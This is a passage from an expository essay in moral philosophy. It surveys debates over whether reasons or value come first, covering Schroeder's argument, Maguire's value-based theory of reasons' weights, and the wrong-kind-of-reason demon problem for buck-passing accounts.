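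Arpaly and Markovits explain cases like this similarly. The fact that Alicia could knock Bob over is only a derivative reason, which depends on the fundamental reason not to hurt him. She is ultimately moved by the thought of touching him, which doesn't match the fundamental reason. If she could knock him over without touching him, her phobia would give her no motive to be careful.

So we need to know what makes a reason fundamental. On one view, which Schroeder associates with Broome and calls the Cleanup Package, a reason is just a fact that explains what you ought to do. Alicia ought to be careful because Bob could get hurt, and the fact that he could get hurt is a reason because it explains what she ought to do, rather than explaining it because it is a reason. But a moral theory should also explain why it matters that Bob could get hurt. One explanation might be that nobody could justify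 to Bob a principle that allowed others to ignore his injuries. Since this is a deeper part of the explanation, the Cleanup Package seems to make it a more fundamental reason. A considerate cyclist who simply doesn't want to hurt Bob would then be acting on a derivative reason, as Alicia is, and only someone who knew the true moral theory in full could act well.

On Schroeder's view, whatever explains why Bob's possible injury is a reason need not be a reason itself. The injury can be the most fundamental reason to be careful even though the theory explains why it is one. The considerate cyclist doesn't need to know this explanation to act well.

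This is the most important step in the argument, and it may not work. A defender of the Cleanup Package doesn't have to count every part of the explanation as a reason. As Wedgwood explains in *The Pitfalls of ‘Reasons’*, Broome defines a reason more narrowly, as a fact with a particular role in a *weighing* explanation of what you ought to do. We can weigh Bob's possible injury against the inconvenience of getting off slowly, but we don't also weigh the theory that explains why injuries matter. So Broome could agree with Schroeder about which parts of the explanation are reasons and still explain reasons in terms of *ought*. Schroeder might reply that we can only weigh facts that are already reasons, but that would be a new argument, and the cases about acting well don't seem to support it.

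### Explaining duty and guiding deliberation

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that good people act on the facts that explain duty. Star, in *Two levels of moral thinking*, starts from three plausible claims that are hard to combine. People can be virtuous without studying philosophy. Virtuous people act for good reasons, and not by luck. And philosophers do something worthwhile when they look for general principles that specify those reasons and that nobody could discover without philosophy. But if it takes philosophy to discover the reasons, it is unclear how people who haven't studied it can act on them.

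Star's solution is that a reason to do something is evidence that you ought to do it. Some reasons are also ultimate reasons, which make acts right or wrong, but many are derivative. Suppose that only pleasure and pain make acts right or wrong. Then the fact that a statement is a lie doesn't make it wrong to say, but it is good evidence that you ought not to say it, since lies generally lead to pain. A decent person can refuse to say something because it is a lie, even if she has never heard of utilitarianism.

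This avoids making virtue depend on moral theory, but Alicia is a problem for it. The fact that she could knock Bob over is excellent evidence that she ought to be careful, so she acts on a good derivative reason. Star could say that she doesn't treat it *as* evidence of what she ought to do. But then good people would have to be thinking about what they ought to do, which is close to Sliwa's view. Star also discusses Joe, who bases all his moral decisions on the positions of the stars, which by coincidence are reliable evidence of what he ought to do. Star accepts that Joe is virtuous if he came to trust the stars in a responsible way. Yet if Joe visits you in hospital because of the stars, he doesn't seem to be acting well, however responsibly he came to trust them.

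Wedgwood also thinks that philosophers have failed to distinguish two kinds of reason. *Normative-explanation reasons* explain what you ought to do, and *ideal-motivation reasons* are what would move you if you were suitably rational and well informed. To show that they differ, he imagines a man with an agonising disease who has only weeks to live. The man asks you to kill him, knowing that his death now would save many innocent people. Wedgwood doubts that there is any reason against killing him. If so, even in ordinary cases the fact that an act is a killing doesn't explain why it is wrong. The explanation is more complicated, such as that the act seriously harms an innocent person without their consent and without doing enough good to justify the harm. But ordinary decent people refrain because of the simple thought that they would be killing someone.

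Schroeder can answer this by distinguishing a reason from the conditions under which it is one. Perhaps the fact that an act is a killing is a reason against it only when the victim hasn't consented, but the lack of consent isn't part of that reason. Then decent people who refrain from an act because it would be a killing are responding to the fact that explains why it is wrong. On Schroeder's reading, The Cleanup Package can't make this distinction, because it counts everything that explains what you ought to do as a reason.

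Wedgwood's argument about uncertainty is harder to answer. Suppose you are half confident that a mushroom is poisonous, and so you don't eat it. Your degree of confidence makes this rational. But "it is poisonous" may be false, and then it can't explain anything. The belief that it is poisonous also guides you no more than the equally strong belief that it isn't. You usually aren't thinking about your own degree of confidence either, and many sensible people have no precise concept of one. A reasons-first philosopher could say that your reason is that the mushroom *might* be poisonous, which is true and is what you have in mind. That sounds right in this case, but we would still need an account of how "might" captures small differences in confidence, which can also change what it is rational to do.

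Wedgwood thinks the underlying mistake is to confuse what a theorist has to know about a rational person with what that person has to know. In his view, rational people need reliable dispositions, but they don't need to be able to explain why those dispositions are good. He concludes that we can define both kinds of reason in terms of what we ought to do or what is good or ideal, so reasons can't come first. As further evidence, he says that ancient Greek had words for "good" and "ought" but none for a normative reason. But a language can lack a word for something basic, and Schroeder's claim is about which normative facts explain others, not about which words people need.

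There are also reasons that nobody could act on, as Schroeder himself points out. In his example, a man loves surprise parties when they surprise him and hates them when they don't. A party waiting for him in the next room is a reason for him to go in, but he can't go in for that reason, because finding out about the party would spoil the surprise. So Schroeder rejects attempts to *define* reasons as whatever good deliberation starts from. The fundamental argument can allow for such exceptions, as long as reasons are usually things we can act on. If the man goes in to fetch his coat, he does what he has reason to do, and it seems right that he gets no credit for responding to the party.

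### How far the argument reaches

Even if the fundamental argument succeeds, it shows only that reasons explain what we ought to do, and perhaps also what it is rational to believe or appropriate to fear. Schroeder hopes to extend the argument to other normative properties one by one, and says it would be interesting even if it didn't apply to all of them.

Schroeder's argument doesn't show that reasons explain value. He allows that other facts may explain why something is a reason, and those could be facts about value. A value-first philosopher can say that Bob's possible injury is a reason for Alicia to be careful because it would be bad for Bob to be hurt. The considerate cyclist needn't think about badness, since on Schroeder's account you don't have to know why something is a reason to act well on it. So his argument helps defend value-first accounts against the complaint that they imply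 good people think about value instead of about each other.

We might extend the argument to goodness by considering attitudes such as wanting. We can distinguish wanting something worth wanting from wanting it for the right reasons, and then argue that reasons explain which things are worth wanting. This would be an argument about goodness if being good were the same as being worth wanting. But a value-first philosopher can reply that things are worth wanting because they are good, which is the claim in dispute.

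### Belief and knowledge

Schroeder develops the programme further in his book *Reasons First* (2021), which is mostly about epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. He asks why the idea that reasons come first is so much more popular in ethics than in epistemology, and he tries to remove two obstacles. He explains in *Précis of Reasons First* (2023) that the idea itself is not the book's thesis.

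One objection to putting reasons first is that an unjustified belief shouldn't justify anything else. If you believe for no good reason that the shops are shut, this shouldn't give you a reason to believe that you can't buy milk. So it seems a belief must be justified before it can give you reasons, which would put justification before reasons. Schroeder answers that we can start with reasons that conflict and let some defeat others. When something looks red to you, you have a reason to believe it is red, namely that you *see* that it is red. If a reliable source tells you that you are wearing rose-coloured glasses, it can't be true both that you are wearing them and that you see that the thing is red, and you should reject the evidence of your eyes.

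Schroeder argues that reasons of this kind must be able to be false, since someone who sees a red ball and someone who sees a white ball under red light can be equally rational in believing that the ball is red. In a review titled *Reasons First*, Schmidt (2023) points out that an opponent can agree that both are rational. If perception gives us objects rather than propositions as reasons, each has the ball in front of her as a reason, although one is wrong about its colour. Wedgwood raises the separate problem that baseless beliefs could still support further beliefs as long as nothing else counts against them. In *Reply to Reasons Latesters* (2023), Schroeder says he would be happy to avoid this by holding that only appearances, not beliefs, give us reasons.

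The other obstacle concerns how much evidence is enough. If the reasons for two actions are equally good, you may do either, but if the evidence for and against a claim is equally good, you shouldn't believe it. So we seem to need a prior notion of justification to say how much more evidence you need. Schroeder replies that you can also believe neither the claim nor its denial, and that there are reasons for doing so besides evidence, such as how bad it would be to be wrong or the prospect of better evidence later. You need stronger evidence that the bank is open on Saturday if finding it closed would ruin you than if it would just be a nuisance. This is what we would expect if reasons were competing, as with the better excuse you need for missing a wedding.

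Schroeder then uses the fundamental argument to explain knowledge. On his account, to know something is to believe it for the reasons that make it correct to believe, just as to act well is to act for the reasons that make an act right. But suppose you count 48 people at a party and conclude that the food you ordered for 60 is enough. There are only 47, because someone moved and you counted him twice. You seem to know there is enough food, though your reason for believing it is false. Schroeder admits that the book has no answer to such cases. You could also have a true reason, that there are *about* 48 people, but he finds it hard to see how your belief could be based on that without undermining one of his own arguments about perception. This matters for his account of acting well too, because his main objection to Sliwa and Johnson King was that their accounts don't extend to knowledge.

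## The value-first account of reasons

Schroeder's argument about duty leaves open what makes a fact a reason. Value-first philosophers answer that value does. If you have a migraine, the fact that a tablet would relieve it is a reason to take the tablet, and they think this is because relief is good. They disagree about how an act has to relate to something good for anyone to have a reason to do it. The earliest modern version of the account doesn't mention reasons.

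### Moore's definition of duty

In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore defines our duty as the act that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. An act is permissible if no alternative would cause more good.

Moore thought he could demonstrate this. To call an act our absolute duty, he says, is to call it unique in respect of value. The act can't be the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, because the same would then be true of every dutiful act. So it must be unique in that the world as a whole will be better if we do it than if we do anything else. The act's own value counts towards that total, but the value of its effects counts just as much. So we should do justice though the heavens fall only if the world gains more from the justice than it loses from the heavens falling.

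The first step assumes most of the conclusion. Ross could say that your duty is unique among your options because it is the one you ought to take, but deny that this makes it unique in *value*. Moore's open question argument also counts against him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that we can ask the open question about "right" and "duty" as well as "good". If "it is pleasant, but is it good?" shows that goodness isn't pleasantness, then "it does the most good, but is it my duty?" should show that duty isn't doing the most good.

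Maguire (2016), in *The Value-Based Theory of Reasons*, has a different complaint, which is that consequentialists in general explain what you ought to do directly in terms of value. Maguire thinks that a value-first philosopher should first explain reasons and their weights in terms of value, and then explain duties in terms of the weights of reasons. The philosopher can then agree with Ross that considerations compete, and doesn't have to say that you ought always to do what you have most reason to do, since that might be something heroic that nobody could demand of you.

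The companion paper Maguire (2016), *Extrinsic Value and the Separability of Reasons*, gives an example of what can go wrong without the middle step. It is better to grieve at a tragedy than to be indifferent to it, and plausibly such grief has some value in itself. Suppose you could shoot the footballer Pelé in front of the crowd at a World Cup final. If enough people were watching, the total value of their grief would exceed the badness of his death, and an act consequentialist with no better option ought to shoot. The middle step doesn't solve this by itself, because each person's grief is valuable and the shooting would bring it about, so it seems to be a reason to shoot. But the step lets Maguire look for a solution in the different ways an act can relate to the values it affects.

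### Raz on value and normativity

Raz explained reasons in terms of value. Kiesewetter (2022), in *Are All Practical Reasons Based on Value?*, reads him as holding that the only reason for doing anything is that the action, or something it leads to, is good in some way. Yet Raz (2008), in *Reason, Reasons and Normativity*, says that everything normative is normative because it provides reasons or is partly constituted by them, which sounds like the reasons-first view.

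On Wodak's way of reconciling the two claims, Raz can say that a novel's merits, unlike its length, are a normative matter because they give people reasons to read it. He can also say that there is a reason to read the novel because it is good.

Raz's view is weaker than the value-first view in two ways. First, he doesn't think value is enough for a reason. According to a 2003 review of his book *Engaging Reason*, he holds that valuable things give reasons to agents who can engage with their value in the right way. He also requires that a reason be something we can respond to with our rational powers. Second, he doesn't seem to explain reasons for belief in terms of value. A fact is a reason for a belief because it is evidence that the belief is true, whether or not holding the belief does any good.

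Maguire doubts that Raz should count as a defender of the value-based theory. He notes that Raz's remarks about value occur in an essay more concerned with motivating reasons. Raz later said that any explanation of what a reason is must use a term with nearly the same meaning, and so won't help anyone who finds reasons puzzling. He also denied that the weight of a reason is proportional to the value at stake. All of this is consistent with the claim that value explains which reasons for action we have, but Raz wouldn't accept a definition of reasons in terms of value, such as Maguire's.

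### Maguire's theory

Maguire starts with facts of the form *doing this would promote that state of affairs*. Many such facts aren't reasons to act. For example, the fact that diving out of the window would promote the breaking of your bones is no reason to dive. On Maguire's theory, such a fact is a reason to do the act if and only if the state of affairs is valuable, and it is a reason because the act would promote the state and the state is valuable. If the state is bad, the fact is a reason against the act.

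The value in this account is final value, and it is neutral, meaning that it isn't relative to any particular person. Maguire says that the badness of a child's drowning has to do with the child's suffering and lost prospects, and nothing to do with whoever is walking past. The theory leaves open which states are valuable. A hedonist can combine it with the claim that only pleasure is valuable, and others can add knowledge, love or ecological diversity.

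The state's value is a *condition* for the fact to be a reason, and isn't normally a reason itself. This distinction makes the value-first answer to Scanlon's redundancy argument more precise.

Maguire uses "promote" to cover both causing a state of affairs and being an instance of it. He once saw a paraplegic woman drive her wheelchair down the middle of Broadway, slowing the traffic to a crawl, and thought it was magnificent. The fact that doing this would be valuable in itself was a reason for her to do it, whatever its effects on the drivers behind her.

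Other philosophers say directly that an act's own final value can ground a reason to do it. Kiesewetter attributes this view to Raz and to Wedgwood's *Intrinsic Values and Reasons for Action* (2009). You may have a reason to go hiking with your friends because spending time with them this way is good, not because the hike would produce anything. It hardly matters in this example whether we call that promoting a value, but Raz and Wedgwood both stress that giving acts their own value keeps their views from being consequentialist. If the value of your hike grounds a reason for you to go, it doesn't follow that you have just as much reason to arrange hikes for strangers. This point is important for agent-relative duties.

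The views also differ about whose good matters. Roger Crisp holds that every ultimate reason for action rests on somebody's well-being, so there is no reason to do what benefits no one. Some value-first accounts are indirect, explaining a reason by the value of a rule or practice rather than the value of the act or its results. They are most appealing for promises and orders, which seem to bind people even when keeping or obeying them would achieve nothing.

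### Weight and means

Maguire argues for his theory mainly on the ground that it explains features of reasons, such as their weights. On his account, the weight of a reason increases with the value of the state that the act would promote, and also depends on how likely the act is to bring that state about. Suppose you would enjoy a holiday in Turkey and one in Greece equally, but have a 75 per cent chance of getting a Turkish visa in time and a 25 per cent chance of getting a Greek one. Other things being equal, you have more reason to apply for the Turkish visa.

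The simplest formula that fits this is:

weight of the reason = value of the state × how much the act raises its probability

Suppose relief from your migraine has a value of 10, and you have two remedies. The first would raise the chance of relief by 0.8 and the second by 0.3. Your reason to take the first then has a weight of 8, and your reason to take the second a weight of 3. These weights alone don't determine which to take. If the first is certain to make you sick, and being sick has a value of −6, you have a reason of weight 6 against taking it. This leaves a balance of 2 in favour of the first remedy, compared with 3 for the second, so you have more reason to take the second.

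Reasons also pass from ends to means. If you have a reason to take the first remedy, you have a reason to go to the pharmacy that sells it. And the reason to go, so far as it comes from the remedy, is never weightier than the reason to take the remedy. It would be strange if both were coincidences.

Maguire's theory derives them. If there is a reason to take the remedy, then taking it promotes something valuable, in this case relief. Going to the pharmacy promotes taking the remedy, and so it promotes relief. By the theory, there is therefore a reason to go. If going raises the chance that you take the remedy by 0.9, and you can get relief in no other way, it raises the chance of relief by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and your reason to go has a weight of 7.2. Multiplying by a probability can't make the number larger, which is why the means never inherits more weight than the end had. (You may still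 have more reason overall to go to the pharmacy than to take the remedy, if you also need toothpaste.)

The derivation assumes that whatever promotes a means to relief also promotes relief, which is not always true. For example, walking to the pharmacy in bright sunlight might make your migraine so much worse that the remedy could no longer help. Going would then make you more likely to take the remedy but no more likely to get relief. Maguire grants that the principle about means needs refining, and says he needs the assumption only for ordinary cases. But the exception seems to support his theory, which implies that relief gives you no reason to go to the pharmacy in this case. That is surely right, and someone who treated the principle about means as basic would have to add the exception separately.

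Maguire thinks this is awkward for philosophers like Scanlon, who hold that we can't explain what a reason is except by saying that it counts in favour of something. They will have to build the connection between ends and means into that idea, whereas the value-based theory gets it from its existing claims about value and promotion. He admits that other theories could do equally well. A desire-based theory could replace the value of relief with the strength of your desire for it. But he adds that Schroeder, the leading recent defender of such a theory, gave up explaining the weight of reasons by the strength of desires, because strong desires for silly things would then give people weighty reasons.

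### Counting the same good once

If you have a reason of weight 8 to take the first remedy because it would relieve your migraine, you also have a reason to take it because you would feel better this evening, and because somebody in your street would be in less pain. All three describe the same relief, so their total weight is still 8. If they were separate reasons of weight 8, they would add up to 24 and outweigh a reason of weight 20 against taking the remedy, which is absurd.

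Maguire says such reasons *overlap*. He illustrates this with a machine that holds one dog treat, which you can release by pressing a button this morning or this afternoon. You have a reason to press it at either time, but it would be silly to cancel two appointments to press it twice. Walking the dog in the woods is different, because two walks are better than one.

Maguire explains when reasons overlap using Fred Feldman's distinction between states that are basically valuable and states that are valuable because of their connection with those. A basically valuable state is one in which an individual has some property that matters for its own sake, described with all the relevant detail and nothing else. For a hedonist, an example might be that Tink, a dog, is happy to a certain degree for a certain time. "Tink is happy while chewing a rubber toy" includes irrelevant detail, while "two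 dogs are happy" leaves out relevant detail. Two reasons for the same act overlap if the states they concern get their value from the same basically valuable state. Only facts about promoting basically valuable states, which Maguire calls basic reasons, contribute weight of their own.

This also helps with the two remedies. Suppose they work independently and you will get no relief without them. Taking both would fail only if each remedy failed, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so taking both raises the chance of relief by 0.86. Your reason to take both has a weight of 8.6 rather than 11, because you can get the relief only once.

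Counting reasons is harder in other cases. When you give to charity, there may be no fact yet about whom you will help, so no particular person's benefit can be the basic reason. Maguire first suggests that the reason is that *someone* will benefit, but this would be equally true if you helped one person or a million. He concludes that we need to represent how many distinguishable benefits there will be and how large they are, without saying whose they are. A pain that lasts for thirty-three minutes and varies in strength is also hard to count, since it could be one bad state, three, or infinitely many. Maguire thinks we don't have to decide, and can divide the pain however we like as long as we don't count the whole and one of its parts as separate reasons. This seems right, but it means that the theory really measures the amount of value at stake, and talk of separate reasons is partly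 a matter of convenience.

The account of overlap helps with the earlier dispute about whether a medicine's goodness can be a reason to take it. Stratton-Lake asked how a reason could have weight without adding to the weight of the others. Maguire would answer that it can overlap with them. Schroeder's example against Additivity involves a similar pair of reasons, Ronnie's love of dancing and the dancing at the party.

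### What people call reasons

People cite many kinds of facts as reasons, and few of them have Maguire's official form. Suppose Frank is ill and you ask, "Is there any reason to take him flowers?" Someone could give a good answer by saying that flowers remind him of his grandmother, that he has good eyesight, or that his trustworthy friend Joe says Frank loves them. Maguire calls this variety the promiscuity of reasons.

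On his account, such facts point to a basic reason without adding weight to it. The basic reason is that the flowers would give Frank a certain amount of pleasure. The memory of his grandmother helps to explain why they would. Frank's eyesight is worth mentioning only if you were worried that he couldn't see them. Even the fact that something is valuable can point to a reason in this way. If you think a vase is worthless, you can learn that you have a reason to save it by being told that it is a priceless Ming.

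Joe's testimony is a little different because it is evidence. It doesn't give you a reason beyond Frank's pleasure. But if you had heard about the flowers only from unreliable Rita, his testimony would make Frank's pleasure more likely from your point of view, so you would have more reason to act. Maguire thinks this may make his theory compatible with Star's view that a reason to do something is evidence that you ought to do it.

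A drawback of this view is that almost everything people offer as a reason has no weight of its own. Maguire can say that ordinary speakers aren't making a mistake, because they are trying to tell each other something useful, not to list the facts that determine what they ought to do. But a reasons-first philosopher can say the same about overlapping reasons, so promiscuity supports the value-based theory less than the link between ends and means does.

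### Acting under the guise of the good

Another argument for explaining reasons by value starts from what it is to act intentionally. Suppose you see a man arranging pebbles in a line and ask him why. If he says it calms him down, you understand what he is doing. If he says it's because there are fourteen pebbles, you don't, unless you can guess what he sees in that. Many philosophers conclude that we act "under the guise of the good". Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, defines this as the thesis that when we do something intentionally, we take doing it to be good. Elizabeth Anscombe famously defended it in 1957, and some philosophers extend it to everything we desire.

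Kiesewetter (2023), in *Egalitarian Justice as a Challenge for the Value-Based Theory of Practical Reasons*, sets out how this would support the value-based theory:

1. To act intentionally is to act for a reason.
2. To act for a reason, you have to take yourself to have a reason.
3. If the value-based theory is true, taking yourself to have a reason involves taking the act to be good in some way.
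4. So the value-based theory explains why people who act intentionally take what they are doing to be good in some way.

In *Goodness and Desire*, Boyle and Lavin (2009) go further and say that the thesis is in effect a claim about what a reason is, namely something that bears on what is good about the thing wanted.

People often do things they know to be bad. This is consistent with the thesis, which requires only that they see *something* good in what they do, as a smoker does in a cigarette. Someone who does a thing because it is bad is a harder case, and Raz devotes a paper to whether this is possible and whether the thesis can allow it. Perhaps a teenager who smokes because his parents think it wicked sees some good in defying them. It is less clear that everyone who acts from spite or self-hatred sees some good in what they do.

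The third step is also weaker than it looks. If the value-based theory is only a real analysis, like the chemists' account of water, reasons might consist in facts about value even if some people take something to be a reason without thinking about value. So the argument works best for philosophers who think the *concept* of a reason involves the concept of good.

Kiesewetter himself notes that the argument supports the value-based theory only for action. When an inconsiderate friend tells you who committed the murder in the novel you are reading, you have a reason to believe it, and you don't need to see anything good about believing it. He also thinks we may be able to replace the guise of the good with a guise of reasons, on which people who act intentionally just take themselves to have some reason for what they do. That would explain why the man with the pebbles puzzles us. We can't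 see how their number could be a reason to arrange them, which leaves open whether this is because we can't see any good in it.

### Explaining why something is a reason

The most direct argument for the value-first account is that we can usually explain why a fact is a reason, and we seem to do so by mentioning something good. For example, the dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go because he would enjoy it. Maguire adds that we can tell when ordinary rules have exceptions by thinking about the values behind them. You plausibly have no reason to stop at a stop sign in an empty desert, because nothing bad would come of driving on. If reasons came first, it seems we would sometimes have to say that one fact is a reason and another isn't, without being able to explain why.

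Scanlon can accept that we can explain why a particular fact is a reason, since he denies only that we can explain what it is to be a reason. He can say that the stop sign gives you no reason in the desert because there is nobody there for you to hit. He replies to the other examples in the same way, citing Ronnie's enjoyment and the danger to other people. These features make going to the party good and dangerous driving bad, but none of the explanations so far needs to appeal to that goodness or badness as well.

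Dancy called the value-first view a layer cake. *Value, Reasons, and Oughts* describes its layers as ordinary features at the bottom, values that depend on those features, and reasons that depend on values. On Scanlon's view, values don't help to ground reasons. But we can't simply remove values from the middle and treat them separately from reasons, because that would bring back the unexplained coincidence that counted against Dancy's own view. Kiesewetter thinks this pushes anyone who gives Scanlon's reply towards the full buck-passing account.

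Both sides then have to leave something unexplained. The value-first philosopher can say that enjoyment gives people reasons because it is good, but she may be unable to explain why it is good. The buck-passer stops one question earlier, at the claim that enjoyment gives people reasons. The value-first side would have an advantage if value could explain things about reasons that can't be explained in terms of reasons themselves. Maguire thinks it can, because a single property that comes in degrees, together with promotion, explains more while assuming less than a basic relation between a fact, a person and an act.

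However, the buck-passer also has a property that comes in degrees, which is how much reason there is to want an outcome. Suppose the reason to want your migraine to go has a strength of 10. If reasons to act come from reasons to want what the act would promote, then the weights of 8 and 3 follow as before, and so do the 7.2 for the trip to the pharmacy and the rule against counting the same relief twice. Kiesewetter notes that one can consistently explain all reasons for action by value and then explain value by reasons for attitudes. So Maguire's points about weight, means and overlap support a view about where reasons for *action* come from that a reasons-first philosopher could hold. But a reasons-first philosopher has to say which reasons for wanting something count toward its value. If someone offers you enough money to want a worthless outcome, you seem to have a strong reason to want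 it, but this doesn't make the outcome any better.

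## Reasons to admire what is not admirable

Suppose a cruel, vain demon will torture you unless you admire him. Nothing about him merits admiration, yet his threat seems to be an excellent reason to admire him. On the buck-passing account, a thing is good if its features give people reasons for pro-attitudes towards it, so the account seems to imply that the demon is good.

*The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) adapts this case from Roger Crisp, whose demon demands that you prefer a saucer of mud. The demon's threat is a wrong kind of reason, and the wrong-kind-of-reason problem is to explain what makes it the wrong kind.

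The problem also arises without demons. In *Reasons*, Lord and Sylvan (2019) imagine a bored schoolboy in the Louvre whose teacher offers him extra credit for being enthralled by the *Mona Lisa*. The extra credit gives him a reason to be enthralled, but it has nothing to do with why the painting is valuable. A similar case arises for hedonists, who think that only pleasure has final value. Many of them accept that people who care only about pleasure get less of it, so a hedonist can have a reason to care about a friend for the friend's own sake. If every such reason conferred final value, hedonism would be self-contradictory, and an account of what goodness *is* shouldn't refute hedonism so easily.

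### The step that fails

According to the positive thesis of the buck-passing account, anything good has features that give reasons for pro-attitudes, and anything with such features is good. Demon cases do not refute the first claim. If the demon forbids you to admire a brave woman, her courage is still a reason to admire her, though the threat is a stronger reason not to.

The second claim fails. The demon's determination to punish you is a feature of him that gives you a reason to admire him, but it doesn't follow that he is good. The refinements that buck-passers have made for other purposes don't help much. Stratton-Lake requires that everyone has the reason and that it comes from the thing itself, but the demon can threaten everyone, and the determination is his own. Rowland explains final value in terms of reasons to respond to a thing for its own sake, but the demon can demand that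 you admire him for his own sake.

So the buck-passer has to say which reasons count, and it would be circular to say that they are the ones that bear on whether the thing is good. Olson thinks this danger is serious. He cites a report by Crisp that Scanlon meant to explain value by only certain kinds of reasons. Suppose one act would be pleasant and another would keep a promise. Each fact is a reason to choose that act, but perhaps only the pleasantness makes an act good. Olson finds it hard to see how Scanlon could explain this difference without mentioning value.

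A solution must therefore exclude the threat without relying on value or on another notion, such as fittingness, that the reasons-first philosopher also hopes to explain.

### Wanting to admire the demon

Parfit and Allan Gibbard would deny that the threat is a reason to admire the demon. In Gibbard's example, Cleopatra orders an unjust execution. It makes sense for her courtier to be angry, but anger would put him in danger, so it also makes sense for him to want not to be angry. Similarly, the threat may be a reason to *want* to admire the demon, and to try to, without being a reason to admire him. If so, there is no reason to admire the demon that the buck-passer needs to exclude.

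Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen don't share this intuition. If someone pays you to intend to drink a toxin, whether or not you drink it, you plausibly have a reason to intend to drink it but no reason to drink it, because the payment depends on the intention. The demon's punishment depends on whether you admire him, not on whether you want to. If the useful effects of an action can be reasons for the action, it is unclear why the useful effects of an attitude can't be reasons for the attitude.

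One could answer that something is a reason for an attitude only if you could have the attitude for that reason. You can go to the dentist because it will stop your toothache, but you can't just start admiring the demon because it will stop him torturing you. This explains the difference between the two cases without mentioning value. However, in Schroeder's example, the surprise party was a reason for a man to go into the next room, even though he couldn't go in for that reason. Anyone who accepts that example can't assume that we can respond to every reason we have.

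Even if Parfit and Gibbard are right, we still need to know why someone's courage is a reason to admire her, whereas a threat is only a reason to want to admire someone. If the answer is that courage makes people admirable and threats don't, the explanation is circular again.

### Reasons that come from the object

Parfit also distinguished object-given reasons, which come from facts about the thing you want, from state-given reasons, which come from facts about your wanting it. Perhaps only object-given reasons count. The saucer of mud has nothing to recommend it, but preferring it saves you from pain.

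Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that for every property of an attitude, the object has a corresponding property. If preferring the mud would save you from pain, the mud has the property of being such that preferring it would save you from pain. Stratton-Lake objects that this is just a roundabout description of the same state-given reason. But as Lang (2008) argues in *The Right Kind of Solution to the Wrong Kind of Reason Problem*, if one reason has two true descriptions, we need some ground for saying that it is of one kind and not the other.

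The mud's partner property does look artificial, so we might count only genuine properties. This may deal with the mud, but not with the demon who wants admiration for himself, because his determination to punish people who don't admire him is as real as his cruelty.

In earlier work, Olson proposed to exclude every property that refers to attitudes, even implicitly. This would exclude the demon's determination, and the proposal doesn't rely on value or fittingness. But it would also exclude some good reasons, since we may have more reason to admire an admirable person if she doesn't care whether anyone admires her. Counting only a thing's internal properties doesn't help either, because Princess Diana's dress may have final value partly because she owned it.

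### Admiring him for his threat

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's favourite proposal starts from the fact that we usually admire people *for* something. When you admire a woman for her courage, her courage both justifies your admiration and is what you admire her for. Perhaps a reason is of the right kind only if it has both roles.

This gives the right result about the hedonist. The fact that caring about your friend will make you happier may be a reason to care, but you care about him for his kindness and his sense of humour. It also works for the original demon. His threat is a reason to admire him, but you would have to admire him for something else, such as his strength.

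Folke Tersman offered a counterexample to the proposal in which a demon demands that you admire him for his determination to punish you if you don't. His determination both gives you a reason to admire him and is what you are to admire him for, yet it makes him worse. Stephen Darwall doubts that anyone could admire a person for such a reason. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that a masochist might, and that the counterexample requires only that such admiration be conceptually possible.

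Justin D'Arms suggested a repair based on the idea that each emotion has a characteristic concern. To be ashamed of something, you have to see it as a weakness, and to admire someone for something, you have to see it as a strength or an achievement. The demon's determination justifies your admiration only because you would rather not be tortured, not because the determination is a strength. So it is a reason of the wrong kind, even though it has both roles.

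This seems to be the right diagnosis of Tersman's demon, but it has two problems. First, "strength" sounds evaluative, so we may have explained being admirable in terms of another kind of value. A buck-passer would have to describe strengths, and the concerns of other emotions, in neutral terms. The second problem is more serious. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that desire has any characteristic concern, since people can want almost anything for almost any feature. If they are right, a demon could demand that you want a worthless outcome for the reason that he will punish you if you don't. The buck-passing account of good *outcomes* relies on reasons to want them, so the repair would not work for that account.

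### Taking away the benefits

Another proposal, from Stratton-Lake, is to count only reasons that are neither instrumental nor derivative. This excludes your reason to admire the demon, which you have only because admiring him is a means to avoiding torture. Lang objects that "derivative" excludes too much. Suppose the demon repents, compensates his victims and devotes himself to protecting the innocent. Lang thinks the demon would then have final value, partly because of the good he does, and that this would make the reason to value him derivative in a sense.

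Stratton-Lake could answer that admiring the reformed demon needn't be a means to anything. Lang's own solution uses this difference by adding a condition to the positive thesis that the features that give us reason for an attitude must still do so if having the attitude doesn't benefit us. If admiring the demon didn't save us from torture, his determination would give us no reason to admire him, even in the case of Tersman's demon, whereas the reformed demon's good works would still give us a reason. It doesn't matter whether we describe the reason as a fact about the demon or about admiring him.

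Lang also considers a demon who exists necessarily and necessarily makes his threat, so there is no possible situation in which you admire him without benefiting. Lang says his test doesn't apply to this demon, so it doesn't imply that the demon is good. But an account of goodness should also imply that the demon *isn't* good, and it can't do so if the test doesn't apply.

Lang's condition also has more ordinary problems. It mentions only benefits to us, so it needs widening to cover a demon who threatens to torture a stranger. It also doesn't exclude reasons that come from duties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggest that parents may have a duty to cherish their children, however unworthy the children are. If that duty gives parents a reason whether or not anyone benefits, Lang's condition lets that reason count towards the children's value.

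The word "benefit" is also a problem, because Scanlon explains what is good for someone in terms of reasons to want it, and a demon can give you a reason to want a dreadful holiday. Scanlon would need to distinguish right from wrong reasons before he could say what a benefit is, so he couldn't use benefits to draw the distinction. Lang could avoid this by taking away all the *effects* of the attitude, good or bad. But some philosophers think that only mental states, such as admiring a landscape, have final value. On their view, you have a reason to admire the landscape for its own sake that doesn't depend on any effects, yet the landscape has no final value. Their view may be false, but the buck-passing account shouldn't rule it out.

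Lang raises the more general worry that, since we test all these formulas against what we already think is good, we may not think about value in the way buck-passers describe. One of his replies, which seems right, is that asking how we find out which reasons count is different from asking what goodness is.

### Knots and table settings

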